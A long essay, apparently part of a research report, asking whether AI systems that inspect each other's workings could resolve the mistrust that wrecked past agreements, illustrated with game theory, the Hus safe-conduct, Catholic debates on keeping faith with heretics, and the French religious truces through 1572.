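# Verifiable commitment and mutual inspection: could AI systems end the mistrust that broke past treaties and truces?

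## Why promises between enemies are hard to believe

Many treaties, ceasefires and religious truces between enemies have collapsed, and others were never agreed, because one side could not tell whether the other meant its promise, was keeping it, or would go on keeping it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that AI systems could escape this problem. People cannot look into each other's minds, but one computer program can, at least in principle, read another. If two AI systems could each examine how the other makes decisions, they might have grounds for trust that human enemies lack. The question is whether they would, and under what conditions.

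In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted concessions from Finland, including some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad if a European war came. The Finnish government refused, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected Stalin to use his improved position to press them for more. Stalin could have promised to stop at the islands, but once he held them nothing would have obliged him to keep his word. Fearon suggests only that this inability to make a believable promise may have helped cause a costly war that both sides wished to avoid.

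### Three doubts about a promise

The Finns worried about what Stalin would do later. That is one of three doubts an enemy's promise can raise, and each requires different evidence.

A more basic doubt is whether the promiser considers the promise binding. Protestants long accused Catholics of holding that promises to heretics did not count. They pointed to the preacher Jan Hus, whom the Council of Constance sent to the stake in 1415 although he had travelled there under a royal safe-conduct. Better drafting does little to ease this suspicion, because the same doubt applies to any further oath the promiser might swear.

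Enemies also doubt each other's present conduct. Whether or not a government signs a weapons ban in good faith, its rivals still have to find out what is in its warehouses. They mainly fear a secret violation, meaning a breach they cannot observe in time to respond.

The Finnish worry remains even when a ruler is sincere and has complied fully. Rulers die or lose office, and a state that gives up little by keeping a promise while it is weak may have to give up much more after ten years of growth. Evidence about its present conduct cannot establish whether it will keep the promise then.

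Verification addresses doubt about a party's present conduct by gathering evidence of whether it is keeping an agreement, such as by counting missiles or asking for receipts. A commitment, in the strict sense used here, is an arrangement that makes a party keep its promise in the future even when it would gain by breaking it. A solemn declaration doesn't do this on its own, but a large enough deposit held by a third party can.

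Mutual inspection means that each party examines the other's inner workings before or during an agreement. In an AI system, those workings could be program code, the weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs), or the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. One inspection might resolve all three doubts, because a party that could see the other's decision rule would know whether the rule treats promises as binding, what it is producing now, and what it will produce when cheating becomes tempting.

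### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard model of this problem in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Suppose two parties, A and B, have agreed to disarm. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it). The numbers below measure how much each party values the result, with A's payoff first.

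| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had kept their word.

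Knowing B's intentions would not solve A's problem. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. A's expected payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, from cooperating and 3*p* from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. Even if a spy in B's cabinet reported with certainty that B would disarm, A would get 3 by cheating and only 2 by cooperating.

A has a reason to cooperate only if something changes the payoffs or makes B's choice depend on A's. Repetition can create that dependence. If the two meet every year and either stops cooperating once betrayed, a cheat gains 1 once and gives up 2 in every later year. The dependence can also come from a program equilibrium, in which each party submits a program that can read the other's, and neither party would gain by submitting a different one.

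Repeated dealings cannot make a promise believable when a single betrayal can destroy the other side. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers a peaceful life to an open gunfight. An agreement to leave each other alone would suit both, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on it. The prospect of many future meetings does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

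### Private information and the inability to commit

The gunslingers belong to a larger argument about why wars happen at all. Fighting destroys things that both sides value. For any war, then, there should be some settlement that gives each side about what it could expect from fighting and spares both the cost. Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding that settlement beforehand, and concluded that two mechanisms do most of the work. (He allowed that some prizes might be impossible to divide, but found this less convincing, since the parties can usually add a side payment or bring in another issue.)

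One reason is that a government has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it to get better terms. When Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more about how much its own army had improved. If Russia had known what Japan knew, it might have offered more. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had described its army's strength, and explaining how the army planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

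The other mechanism is the inability to commit. In Fearon's models of it, the parties have no private information and their motives never change. He stresses that "states understand each other's motivations perfectly". They still cannot settle, because their situation will give at least one of them a reason to go back on the terms, and everyone can see this. Real cases can contain both mechanisms, and Fearon thinks the Finnish one did.

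AI systems that can read each other could resolve mistrust caused by private information, as long as the side with something to hide is able and willing to disclose it. If the obstacle is that one side cannot commit to keeping its promise, seeing that it sincerely wants peace does not help. The inspecting system would have to see something that will still govern that side's conduct after circumstances change.

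### Two kinds of trust

Enemies often differ in their moral views as well as their interests, and their moral differences can make deals possible. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gave such deals their name. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the exchange makes the world better. Such trades can work even between opponents. If two people were each about to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, one for gun control and one against, they could agree to send the $2,000 to a charity they both admire instead.

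Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle to these trades, and distinguishes two kinds of trust. The first, factual trust, is confidence that the other party will do its part. Victoria doesn't see every meal Paul eats, and the deal has no end date. Ord describes their position as a Prisoner's Dilemma and lists familiar remedies. Occasional checks, such as a look at the year's donation receipts, turn a single round into a repeated game. The parties can also put money in escrow, which whoever breaks the deal forfeits. A large enough deposit will deter cheating even when the chance of discovery is low. With the payoffs given earlier, where cheating gains 1, the deposit must be worth more than 10 if the chance of discovery is one in ten. But someone has to hold the deposit, and hostile states may not find anyone they both accept.

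A person's ethics can make factual trust, the confidence that they will do their part, harder to establish. Ord notes that under most versions of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, it would be wrong to keep one's side of a deal when nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not hurt one's reputation. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong is a safer partner. Even people who wish each other no harm can therefore doubt whether a promise binds.

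Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done its part without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat regardless, Victoria gains nothing from the deal. A state that pays another to abandon a weapons programme faces the same problem, because it must judge whether the programme would have gone ahead without the payment. In Ord's view, contract law doesn't help. Longer agreements make the problem worse, because it gets harder to say what someone would have been doing years later without the agreement. Paul himself may not know what he would have done. A computer program could conceivably be tested by running one copy that has received the offer and another that has not, and comparing what they do.

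### The argument from inspection

The expectation that AI systems will reach agreement more easily than people do is not new. Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggested that AIs might even merge into a single agent by combining their goals, and traced discussion of that idea back to at least 2009. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* comes closer to mutual inspection. It starts from Fearon's two mechanisms and describes how artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with abilities as broad as a person's, might overcome them. Each AGI could make copies of itself and let the other side examine them until it is satisfied about what commitments are in place. Alternatively, the parties could build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

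The essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, applies similar reasoning to states. Rival powers would hand control of their weapons to an AI system that enforces agreed rules, rather as the American states gave control of armed force to a federal government. To make that safe, their AIs could inspect each other's weights or train the enforcer jointly. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* favours keeping it possible for rivals to agree to share power and the benefits of advanced AI, but warns that such deals would need far stronger enforcement than exists today.

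These writers do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, and several of them list ways in which it could fail. Reduced to its premises, the argument from inspection runs as follows:

1. Past agreements failed because the parties could not check each other's promises.
2. AI systems can show each other how they decide.
3. The party that looks can understand what it sees.
4. What it sees is what the other party is really running, and will go on running.
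5. Showing it does no greater harm than the mistrust it removes.

If all five claims hold, mutual inspection would remove mistrust as a cause of broken agreements. The first claim is about history, and Fearon's distinction already makes it contestable, because an agreement can fail when nothing holds the parties to it, even if both sides know all the facts.

The second premise depends partly on timing. Clifton points out that AIs opaque to one another might have to redesign themselves, or build more transparent successors, before they could show anything useful about themselves. A party that spent months on this during a race for power could fall dangerously behind. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect an opponent's workings.

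On the third, *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that a model's weights alone do not show how it will behave. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, similarly objects that agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are opaque and cannot make practical use of solutions that require agents to read each other's source code. Clifton raises the possibility that running expensive simulations of a complex AI would be the only way to learn how willing it is to fight. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that the two sides need only enough verification to reach an agreement, and if war would be ruinous, both may accept a good deal of uncertainty to avoid it.

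The Finnish worry also applies to the fourth premise. A copy handed over for examination might not be the system that makes the decisions, and even an accurate copy is poor evidence about a system that its owner can replace the next morning. Building the system jointly does not obviously solve this, since one of the builders could sabotage it.

A party that opens itself to inspection may reveal a weakness along with its good faith. Clifton suggests letting copies of the parties inspect each other in isolation and report back only what the bargain requires. Credibility can also do harm, because an agent that can make its promises believable can do the same for its threats. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, threats that are carried out could destroy most of the value of a future built on trade and compromise. Two parties might also commit to incompatible demands before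 either knows what the other has done, and Clifton observes that no amount of credibility solves that problem.

The next sections test these premises against the historical record, the mathematics of programs that read each other's code, and what engineers can establish about real AI systems. They begin with the accusation that developed around Hus's safe-conduct.

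## The claim that promises to heretics do not bind

Jan Hus was a priest in Prague who preached against the corruption of the clergy and defended the writings of the English theologian John Wyclif. The pope had excommunicated him, barring him from the sacraments and the company of other Catholics, but he went on preaching. In 1414 a general council of the Catholic Church was about to meet at Constance, in southern Germany, mainly to end a schism in which three men claimed to be pope. Its organisers also wanted to suppress heresy, meaning stubborn belief contrary to the Church's teaching. Hus hoped to clear his name there. Since he might well face trial, he first negotiated a safe-conduct from Sigismund, the German king and heir to the Bohemian crown. A safe-conduct was a ruler's written order that the holder may travel unharmed.

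### Hus at Constance

The document, dated 18 October 1414, placed Hus under the protection of the king and the Empire. It ordered princes of the Church and secular rulers to allow him "freely to go, stop, tarry, and return". Hus had already left Prague, relying on Sigismund's promise that the document would follow. He reached Constance in early November and received it there a few days later.

On 28 November the cardinals summoned Hus to the pope's residence and kept him there under guard. Lea's nineteenth-century *History of the Inquisition* reports that Sigismund ordered Hus's release and threatened to break open the prison. When Sigismund reached Constance at Christmas, he made a show of leaving again in protest, and the cardinals replied that they would break up the council unless he gave way. On 1 January 1415 he declared the council free to proceed against anyone accused of heresy,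 and in April he revoked his safe-conducts. By June he was telling Hus that he would sooner prepare the fire with his own hands than protect him in his errors. The council condemned Hus on 6 July and handed him to Sigismund, because a Church court could not shed blood. The city's officers burned him the same day.

Churchmen and fellow rulers had offered Sigismund reasons to give way. Creighton's *The Council of Constance and the Bohemian Reformers* reports a letter in which King Ferdinand of Aragon argued that nobody could break faith with a man who had already broken faith with God. The Bishop of Arras compared the safe-conduct to the oath of the biblical king Herod, who promised a girl whatever she asked for and so had to behead John the Baptist. On the bishop's view, a promise does not bind if keeping it would be a crime. Ferdinand's argument would cancel any promise made to a heretic,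 even one unrelated to religion, while the bishop's would cancel only promises that protected heresy, no matter who had received them.

### What the safe-conduct covered

Historians still disagree about whether the council violated the document or acted outside its scope. Kejř, Hoke and Provvidente hold that the document protected Hus on imperial territory but not from a Church court. Fudge (2016), in *Jan Hus in the Medieval Ecclesiastical Courts*, calls the trial political but neither unfair nor illegal.

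Scott argues for a wider reading of Sigismund's safe-conduct in *To Go, Stay, Tarry, and Return*. Constance was an imperial city, so Sigismund's protection applied where the council sat. She also compares the wording with safe-conducts from elsewhere in Europe. In 1276 King Peter III of Aragon promised two Muslims accused of murder that they could come, stay and return safely while they gave evidence. In 1365 Peter IV protected a prisoner from punishment for all his past crimes, provided he did not become a heretic. Rulers therefore knew how to exclude heresy from a safe-conduct, and Sigismund wrote no such exception although everyone expected Hus to face the charge.

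The comparison has a weakness, since nobody doubted that the Aragonese kings could give orders to their own officers, whereas people at Constance disputed whether a king could restrain a council of the Church. In Scott's view, Sigismund had guaranteed that Hus could go home after his trial, probably as a condemned man awaiting execution. She does not claim that Hus had immunity from the trial itself.

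It is easier to establish how people understood the document in 1415. When Bohemian nobles complained that May about the broken safe-conduct, the council answered that Hus's friends had obtained it fifteen days after his arrest. This was untrue, and Sigismund contradicted it in open session. Lea reasons that if anyone had regarded the document as a mere travel pass, the council would have used that excuse instead. But the council's lawyers had told Sigismund that no law could give a heretic the protection of a safe-conduct. Sigismund had most likely promised more than the lawyers believed any king could give.

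That makes it hard to say which of the previous section's three doubts about a promise Hus should have had. Sigismund's anger at the arrest suggests that he meant his promise when he made it, although Lea thinks him thoroughly untrustworthy and describes him deceiving both sides in later negotiations. If he was sincere, a perfect view into his mind in October 1414 would have shown Hus an honest intention. To protect Hus, it would also have had to show how Sigismund would act once keeping his word threatened the council on which he had staked his reputation.

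### What the council declared

The burning caused fury in Bohemia, and on 23 September 1415 the council issued a declaration in its defence. As Lea summarises it, no safe-conduct from a secular ruler could harm the Catholic faith or stop a competent court from trying and condemning a heretic or a suspect, even if he had come only because he trusted the safe-conduct. Put this way, it is a claim about jurisdiction. On the council's view, a king could no more promise someone immunity from the Church's courts than a mayor can promise a visitor immunity from the national courts.

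Creighton gives a much broader wording from the same day, under which "neither by natural, divine, nor human law was any promise to be observed" if it prejudiced the Catholic faith. This covers every kind of promise and leaves the Church to judge which ones harm the faith. CCEL's *Huss at Constance*, a chapter from Schaff's Protestant history of the Church, cites two places in the council's printed records, so the two wordings may come from different texts.

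The narrower declaration has the clearer later history. A papal bull confirmed it in February 1418, and the summary of the papal register on British History Online describes it as a ruling that safe-conducts which secular princes grant to heretics or suspects "are not to be observed". The summary doesn't mention loans or treaties, but an outsider could still reasonably find the ruling alarming. It removes the prince's duty to do what he can for the person he has promised to protect, a duty that remains when a court merely asserts its own jurisdiction.

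The Bohemians changed how they negotiated. When the Council of Basel invited Hus's followers to talks in 1432, they already had safe-conducts from Sigismund, the council and the city of Eger, and they asked for more from the city of Basel and several German princes. The princes agreed to provide troops as an escort and to forfeit their lands to the Bohemians if anyone broke the guarantee and failed to make amends. Both sides accepted in writing that nobody could cite Church law to set the safe-conducts aside. The pledge of land was a commitment in the strict sense, because the princes stood to lose their lands over a breach whatever they privately thought about heretics. Lea considers these precautions unnecessary, since the Hussites had a formidable army. Five years later, with peace made, Sigismund urged the Hussite leader John Rokyzana to visit the council and gave his word of honour that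 it was safe, but Rokyzana refused to go.

### Property and loyalty in canon law

The council's lawyers were applying older rules. Canon law, the Church's legal system, had long attached worldly penalties to heresy, and *Trust Beyond Faith* (Decock, 2016) traces some of them back to the Christian Roman emperors. In the canon *Cum secundum leges*, Pope Boniface VIII declared that heretics lost their goods automatically. He reasoned that people already forfeited property for lesser offences, such as an incestuous marriage. As a safeguard, he barred secular lords from seizing anything until a Church judge had given sentence. Lawyers counted debts owed to a heretic among his goods, so a borrower might wonder whether he still had to repay the loan, and to whom.

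A heretic lost *dominium*, a Latin term that covered authority over people as well as ownership of things. In the eleventh century, Pope Gregory VII excommunicated Emperor Henry IV during a conflict over who appointed bishops. Gregory's canon *Nos sanctorum* released everyone who had sworn loyalty to an excommunicated lord and forbade them to remain loyal. A canon in Gregory IX's *Decretalium compilatio*, a law collection of 1234, extended the release to anyone tied to an open heretic by any pact, however firmly secured. Its heading refers to release "from every obligation", but its text frees people only from fealty, homage and obedience. A reader who stopped at the heading could easily conclude that a heretic's creditors and trading partners had also lost their claims.

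Medieval lawyers disagreed about ordinary debts. Hostiensis, a thirteenth-century cardinal, held that a contract with an excommunicated person bound only that person, since otherwise the punishment would be pointless. Panormitanus, the leading canon lawyer of the early fifteenth century, thought such contracts bound both sides, but he advised debtors not to pay while the excommunication lasted and to leave the money in a sacred place instead. Under this rule, an excommunicated merchant could enforce his claim only after making peace with the Church. Protestants who later accused Catholics of refusing to honour debts to heretics were exaggerating a position that respected Catholic lawyers had taken.

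### Varna and the Polish oath

Those who made the accusation also cited a broken treaty. In 1444 Vladislaus, king of Poland and Hungary, made peace with the Ottoman sultan Murad II. Cardinal Cesarini, the pope's representative, urged Vladislaus to attack anyway. He did, and the sultan's army defeated and killed him at Varna, on the Black Sea. Historians still argue over whether Vladislaus had personally ratified the peace. Later writers seldom doubted that he had broken his word, but they drew opposite lessons from it. Voltaire, in a passage Decock quotes, wrote that Catholics thought it a duty to break faith with heretics and therefore a still greater virtue to break it with Muslims. The Jesuit Martin Becanus used the same battle to show that God punishes Christians who break treaties with unbelievers.

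Varna is weak evidence for a doctrine about promises to heretics. A papal representative encouraged the attack, but a government can break a treaty for ordinary military reasons, and the defeat doesn't show whether the treaty was binding.

A similar story comes from Poland. In 1573 the Polish nobility elected Henry of Valois, the French king's brother, and required him to swear that he would keep the peace between Catholics and Protestants. Protestant histories report that Cardinal Stanislaus Hosius, a Polish bishop who strongly opposed the Reformation, told Henry that the oath did not bind him. Unless Hosius's own letters support this report, it should count as an accusation by his opponents. If it is accurate, it shows that one very senior churchman applied the doctrine to a political settlement. Henry secretly left Poland in June 1574 to take the French throne, before anyone could learn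 whether he would have kept his oath.

### The Catholic refutations

By then Catholic scholars had begun to argue that promises to heretics do bind. Decock connects this to the religious wars, which had filled Europe's markets with merchants of different faiths who needed to rely on each other's contracts. The Spanish canon lawyer and bishop Diego de Covarrubias (1512–1577) rejected Panormitanus's advice to debtors. The Church told Catholics to avoid excommunicated people, but Covarrubias thought that handing over money involved too little contact to matter. He also argued that the canons releasing people from their obligations applied only to a subject's oath of loyalty to a prince, not to private debts.

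In 1585 the Louvain theologian Johannes Molanus published a short treatise at Cologne on keeping faith with heretics. He cited Covarrubias but relied mainly on examples from the Bible. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit, gave a more legal argument in 1603. Gregory VII had allowed people to give things to an excommunicated person out of humanity, and Suárez reasoned that if charity was a good enough reason, paying a debt was a better one. An excommunicated creditor could not sue, but he kept his right to the money and could collect it outside the courts. Suárez did not extend all of this to heretics, since he accepted that particular Roman and canon laws cancelled contracts made by heretics and apostates (people who had abandoned the faith), even though excommunication alone did not.

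Leonardus Lessius, a Jesuit who advised merchants in Antwerp, went further in 1605. He looked for any law that could free a debtor from paying a heretic and found none. He argued that human laws against heretics were penal laws, which judges should read narrowly, and that on a narrow reading they affected only the loyalty subjects owed to a prince. He found no divine law in the Bible that released anyone from a debt to a heretic, and noted that in Paul's letter to the Romans even pagans have a right to payment.

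The fullest answer came from Becanus, who taught theology in Germany and later became confessor to Emperor Ferdinand II. Decock dates his treatise on keeping faith with heretics to 1608, though others put the first printing at Mainz in 1607. Becanus began by asking why any promise binds. He argued that every promise requires truthfulness, meaning that a person's words must match both thoughts and deeds. It also requires fidelity, because whoever accepts a promise gains a right to demand what was promised. If each side gives something in return, as in a sale, breaking the promise is also an injustice. If the parties have sworn an oath, whoever breaks it also commits perjury, an offence against God.

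Becanus then argued that none of these duties allows exceptions. Catholic theologians agreed that lying is always a sin. Perfidy, injustice and sacrilege are worse than a simple lie, so they must always be sins too. An act that is wrong by its nature cannot become right under any pretext, and lying to a Calvinist is as much a lie as lying to a Catholic. He concluded that a Catholic who has made a contract or treaty with a heretic must keep it fully and sincerely.

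Becanus also answered the argument that Ferdinand of Aragon had put to Sigismund two centuries earlier. Heretics may well have broken faith with God, he wrote, but that is for God to judge and has nothing to do with contracts between people. In the Bible, Joshua kept a treaty with the Gibeonites, who were unbelievers, and God later punished King Saul for breaking it. Becanus asked why Christians should owe good faith to idolaters and Turks but not to heretics.

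Becanus did not argue this out of sympathy with Protestants. He compared heresy to a contagious disease and advised Catholics to avoid doing business with heretics where they could. In the introduction to his English translation, *Martinus Becanus, on the duty to keep faith with heretics*, Decock (2019) describes Becanus as opposed to religious freedom in principle, though Becanus allowed that a prince might have good reasons to tolerate more than one faith. That concession helps answer an objection. The Bishop of Arras had told Sigismund that a promise to do something wicked is void, and someone who accepted everything Becanus wrote about truthfulness and fidelity could still say the same of a promise to leave heretics in peace. But if a prince may lawfully tolerate heretics to prevent a greater evil, the promise is not a promise to do wrong, and Becanus's reasons for keeping it apply. His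 own conduct was consistent with this argument, since the emperor granted toleration to the Protestant nobles of Lower Austria on his advice.

### Where the refutations stopped

These works taught that Catholics had to repay loans from Protestants, but offered Protestants less reassurance about politics. Covarrubias and Lessius protected private contracts by insisting that the canons dealt only with political loyalty, which left the Church's power over that loyalty intact. Becanus narrowed this power a little. He held that excommunication by itself did not take away a heretic's property or his authority over subjects, because the law treated that loss as a separate penalty, which could still follow.

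Popes had already put this into practice in Bohemia. Its king from 1458, George of Poděbrady, belonged to the moderate Hussites, whose religious settlement rested on an agreement with the Council of Basel. According to Lea, Pope Pius II declared this agreement void in 1464, on the ground that no pope had confirmed it. His successor, Paul II, summoned George to stand trial for heresy within six months, but released George's subjects from their allegiance before the six months were up. In 1468 Paul had a crusade preached against Bohemia. George's Catholic neighbour Matthias Corvinus of Hungary received a claim to the kingdom and invaded. In 1570 Pius V similarly released the subjects of Elizabeth I of England from their allegiance.

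Property was somewhat safer. The confiscation canon was still in force, but Becanus argued that it required a court judgment against the individual heretic and then officials to carry it out, so a debtor had to pay a heretic until both had happened. He added that such confiscations hardly ever took place in Germany. That depended on the Church and the local prince continuing to leave the law unused, and in Spain and Italy they used it.

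### Who believed the accusation

Becanus called it an outright lie that Catholics taught people to break faith with heretics. He thought Protestants spread the story so that they could break their own agreements with Catholics and go unpunished. He was a professional controversialist who gave his enemies no benefit of the doubt, but the incentive he described was real. People who claim that the other side does not feel bound by its promises have a ready excuse to break their own. The religious truces in France and Germany gave both sides many occasions to use that excuse.

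The accusation outlived the religious wars. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that governments should tolerate a wide range of religions, but he excluded those who taught that "faith is not to be kept with heretics". He reasoned that because such people also decide who counts as a heretic, they are claiming a right to break promises to anyone outside their own church whenever they like. He raised the same objection to the claim that excommunicated kings forfeit their crowns. Locke didn't name Catholics in that passage, but his readers would hardly have needed him to. Becanus allowed no right to break promises to heretics, so Locke's argument about promises doesn't apply to him, but the Catholic refutations had left in place the power over kings that Locke also objected to.

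A century later, in 1788, English Catholics were asking for relief from the laws against them, and the prime minister, William Pitt, wanted an authoritative statement of what their Church taught. The Catholics' committee asked six Catholic universities (Paris, Louvain, Douai, Alcalá, Salamanca and Valladolid) whether the pope had any civil authority in England, whether he could release the king's subjects from their oath of allegiance, and whether any Catholic principle justified breaking faith with heretics. All six answered no to all three questions, and the theologians at Louvain said they were astonished that anyone could still ask. Parliament passed a relief act in 1791.

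The second answer went well beyond Lessius, because it rejected altogether the claim that subjects could be released from their allegiance. It is unclear how far the replies changed anyone's mind. The papacy had stopped recognising the Stuart claim to the British throne in 1766, so the government already had much less to fear from Catholic loyalties by the time it asked.

A denial is weak evidence here, because a person who thinks it permissible to deceive heretics could also deceive them about that. Suppose a minister believed there was a one in five chance that Catholics secretly held the doctrine. If those who held it would deny it just as readily as those who did not, a denial should leave his estimate at one in five. The equivocal oaths that some Catholics defended, discussed in a later section, made such suspicions harder to dismiss. A book like Becanus's is better evidence than a denial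 addressed to Protestants, because he was also instructing Catholics. A confessor who learned from it that breaking a contract with a Calvinist was a mortal sin would probably have told his penitents.

Mistrust of this kind can ruin an agreement even if nobody holds the doctrine. Suppose that each party to the disarmament agreement from the previous section would feel guilt worth 2 points if it cheated a partner who had kept faith, and none if the partner had cheated too. Cheating a faithful partner is then worth 3 − 2 = 1 and keeping faith with one is worth 2, so two parties who trust each other will both disarm. Against a cheat, cheating is still better by 1. If *p* is the chance that the other side will keep its word, keeping faith is worth 3*p* − 1, as before, but cheating is now worth only *p*, so keeping faith is better when *p* is above one half. Two honest parties who each believed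 that the other's religion probably permits treachery would both break the agreement, and each could then cite the other's breach as evidence for its suspicion.

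## Religious truces in France and Germany that suspicion wore down

Between 1562 and 1598 the Catholic majority in France fought eight civil wars with the Huguenots, Protestants who followed the teaching of John Calvin. The Crown usually ended a war with an edict of pacification, a law that set out where Huguenots could worship and what rights they had. These edicts were confessional truces, in which religious communities agree to coexist although each believes the other is in error. Most lasted only a few years.

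The French Crown's view of toleration as temporary caused more trouble than working out the terms. The edict of January 1562 allowed Huguenot services only outside the towns. In 1563 the Edict of Amboise replaced this with a more practical rule, under which Huguenots could worship on certain nobles' estates, in places where they already held services, and in others that the king granted. According to Musée protestant's *Point de vue synoptique des huit édits* (2014), the Edict of Nantes kept the same three categories in 1598. But a French king had a duty to defend religious unity, so he could offer toleration only until his subjects shared one faith again. Even a Huguenot who believed that the king meant exactly this could still feel unsafe.

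### From Bayonne to Meaux

The edict of January 1562 failed within three months, after the Duke of Guise's men killed Huguenots at a service in Vassy. The Edict of Amboise held for more than four years, but a meeting midway through, in June 1565, did it lasting damage. Catherine de' Medici, mother of the young king Charles IX, travelled to Bayonne, near the Spanish border, to see her daughter, the queen of Spain. The Duke of Alba represented the Spanish king, Philip II. The two courts held public festivities and private talks for almost three weeks.

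*L'amiral de Coligny*, an older biography of the Huguenot leader Gaspard de Coligny, reports that Alba asked Catherine to expel the Protestants from France. She answered that her son's subjects obeyed him, and tried to keep the conversation to her children's marriages. She did not agree to a massacre. But the Huguenots knew only that the talks had taken place and that nobody would reveal the outcome. They decided that Alba had proposed to massacre them. They had suspected the Duke of Guise of planning a massacre in 1560, and the Catholic commander Montmorency in 1563.

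Two years later Alba led a large army past France's eastern frontier on its way to the Netherlands. The Crown hired 6,000 Swiss soldiers as a precaution and kept them after the Spaniards had gone. Musée protestant's *The second war of religion (1567-1568)* adds that Huguenot leaders feared the growing influence of the Cardinal of Lorraine, a member of the Guise family, over the king. On 28 September 1567 Coligny and the Prince of Condé tried to seize Charles near Meaux, east of Paris, with about 1,500 men. The court was warned and escaped to Paris, guarded by the Swiss soldiers. The Huguenots then besieged the city.

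Fear can make such an attack look sensible even to people who think a plot unlikely. Suppose the Huguenots would lose 2 units by starting a war, whether or not the court was plotting against them. By waiting, they would lose 10 if there was a plot and nothing if there was not. Attacking is then the better choice if they think the chance of a plot is above one in five.

Their doubt was mainly about the Crown's present conduct, and a trustworthy record of what Catherine had told Alba might have eased it. She had no good way to provide one, because publishing her refusal would have offended Spain, and a court planning a massacre would have published the same refusal. The Swiss soldiers raised a further doubt that no record from 1565 could settle, because the court might have changed its mind since.

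Charles saw the attack as unprovoked. Wenzel (2020), in *»Ruine d'estat«*, a study of how the parties to these wars argued about security, quotes a letter in which Charles told the Duke of Ferrara of a conspiracy that threatened his own life and his family's. He had publicly reaffirmed the Edict of Amboise on 10 September, less than three weeks before the attack, and believed he had never stopped the Huguenots from enjoying their rights under it, so he took Meaux as a deliberate breach. Condé's side answered with many pamphlets claiming that a Catholic plot had forced it to act. Defending the attack was awkward because in 1562 Condé had accused the Catholic leaders of much the same thing, taking control of the king by force.

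The attack thus gave the Crown good evidence for a suspicion that had until then rested on much less. The next peace, made in March 1568, lasted about six months.

### The peace of 1570 and the killings of 1572

The third war ended in August 1570 with the Peace of Saint-Germain, which King Charles IX declared perpetual and irrevocable. Arlette Jouanna's *Trial by Suspicion* (2015) describes him as firmly committed to it. But the edict required both sides to forget past violence, and many Catholic preachers and pamphleteers refused. They thought that forgetting what Catholics had done to defend the true faith came close to abandoning that faith.

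Catherine hoped to strengthen the peace by marrying her daughter Margaret to Henry of Navarre, a Protestant prince. Coligny had stayed in the Huguenot port of La Rochelle from late 1570 into 1571 because he had little trust in royal promises of safety. After he returned to court, everyone watched him for clues. In *Un massacre parisien*, a review of Jouanna's book on the massacre, Fernandez (2007) describes how French and foreign observers puzzled over a conversation in which Coligny kept his hat on before the king, then ceremoniously took it off. Even the unusually well-informed Spanish ambassador struggled to interpret such signs, which everyone involved had an interest in staging.

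The wedding took place in Paris on 18 August 1572. Four days later a gunman named Maurevert shot and wounded Coligny. On 23 August the royal council decided to kill the Huguenot leaders, who were still in the city as wedding guests. Early the next morning, St Bartholomew's Day, soldiers serving the king and the Duke of Guise killed Coligny and perhaps fifty others. Parisians then began killing Huguenots across the city, and Catholics in other towns did the same over the next weeks. Fernandez estimates that 3,000 or more people died in Paris and up to 10,000 elsewhere.

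Huguenots at the time mostly believed that the king had planned the massacre in advance. According to *La mémoire protestante de la Saint-Barthélemy en France*, they remembered it as royal treason or as a conspiracy of the pope and Spain. Most twentieth-century historians rejected the idea that the massacre was long prepared, but many still blamed Catherine for the attempt on Coligny. Jouanna doubts that she was responsible. In her account, Maurevert had a private grudge, and his unknown backers wanted to destroy the peace. The council then panicked and had the Huguenot leaders killed, expecting this to restore the king's authority, but lost control of the city. Jouanna found no evidence in the Spanish archives that Spain had organised a plot.

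Denis Crouzet takes a darker view of the Crown in *Paris criminel* (2024). According to Goderniaux's *A total history of the Saint-Bartholomew's Day Massacre* (2025), Crouzet thinks Charles and Catherine wanted to reunite France in one faith and made concessions so that the Huguenots would lower their guard. He does not claim that they planned the general massacre. Preachers had told Parisians for years that God demanded action against heresy, and the Parisians took the killing of the Huguenot leaders as their signal. Crouzet therefore calls the massacre both improvised and calculated. He estimates 4,000 to 7,000 victims and holds the whole city responsible, whereas Jérémie Foa, who has traced individual killers, attributes most of the murders to a small group.

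The evidence cannot settle what Charles intended. Crouzet argues that the court hid its purpose and deliberately left few documents, but there would also be few documents about a plot if the court had nothing to hide until 23 August. The timing favours Jouanna, because a court that meant the peace as a trap would be unlikely to shoot one man and then leave the rest nearly two days to escape.

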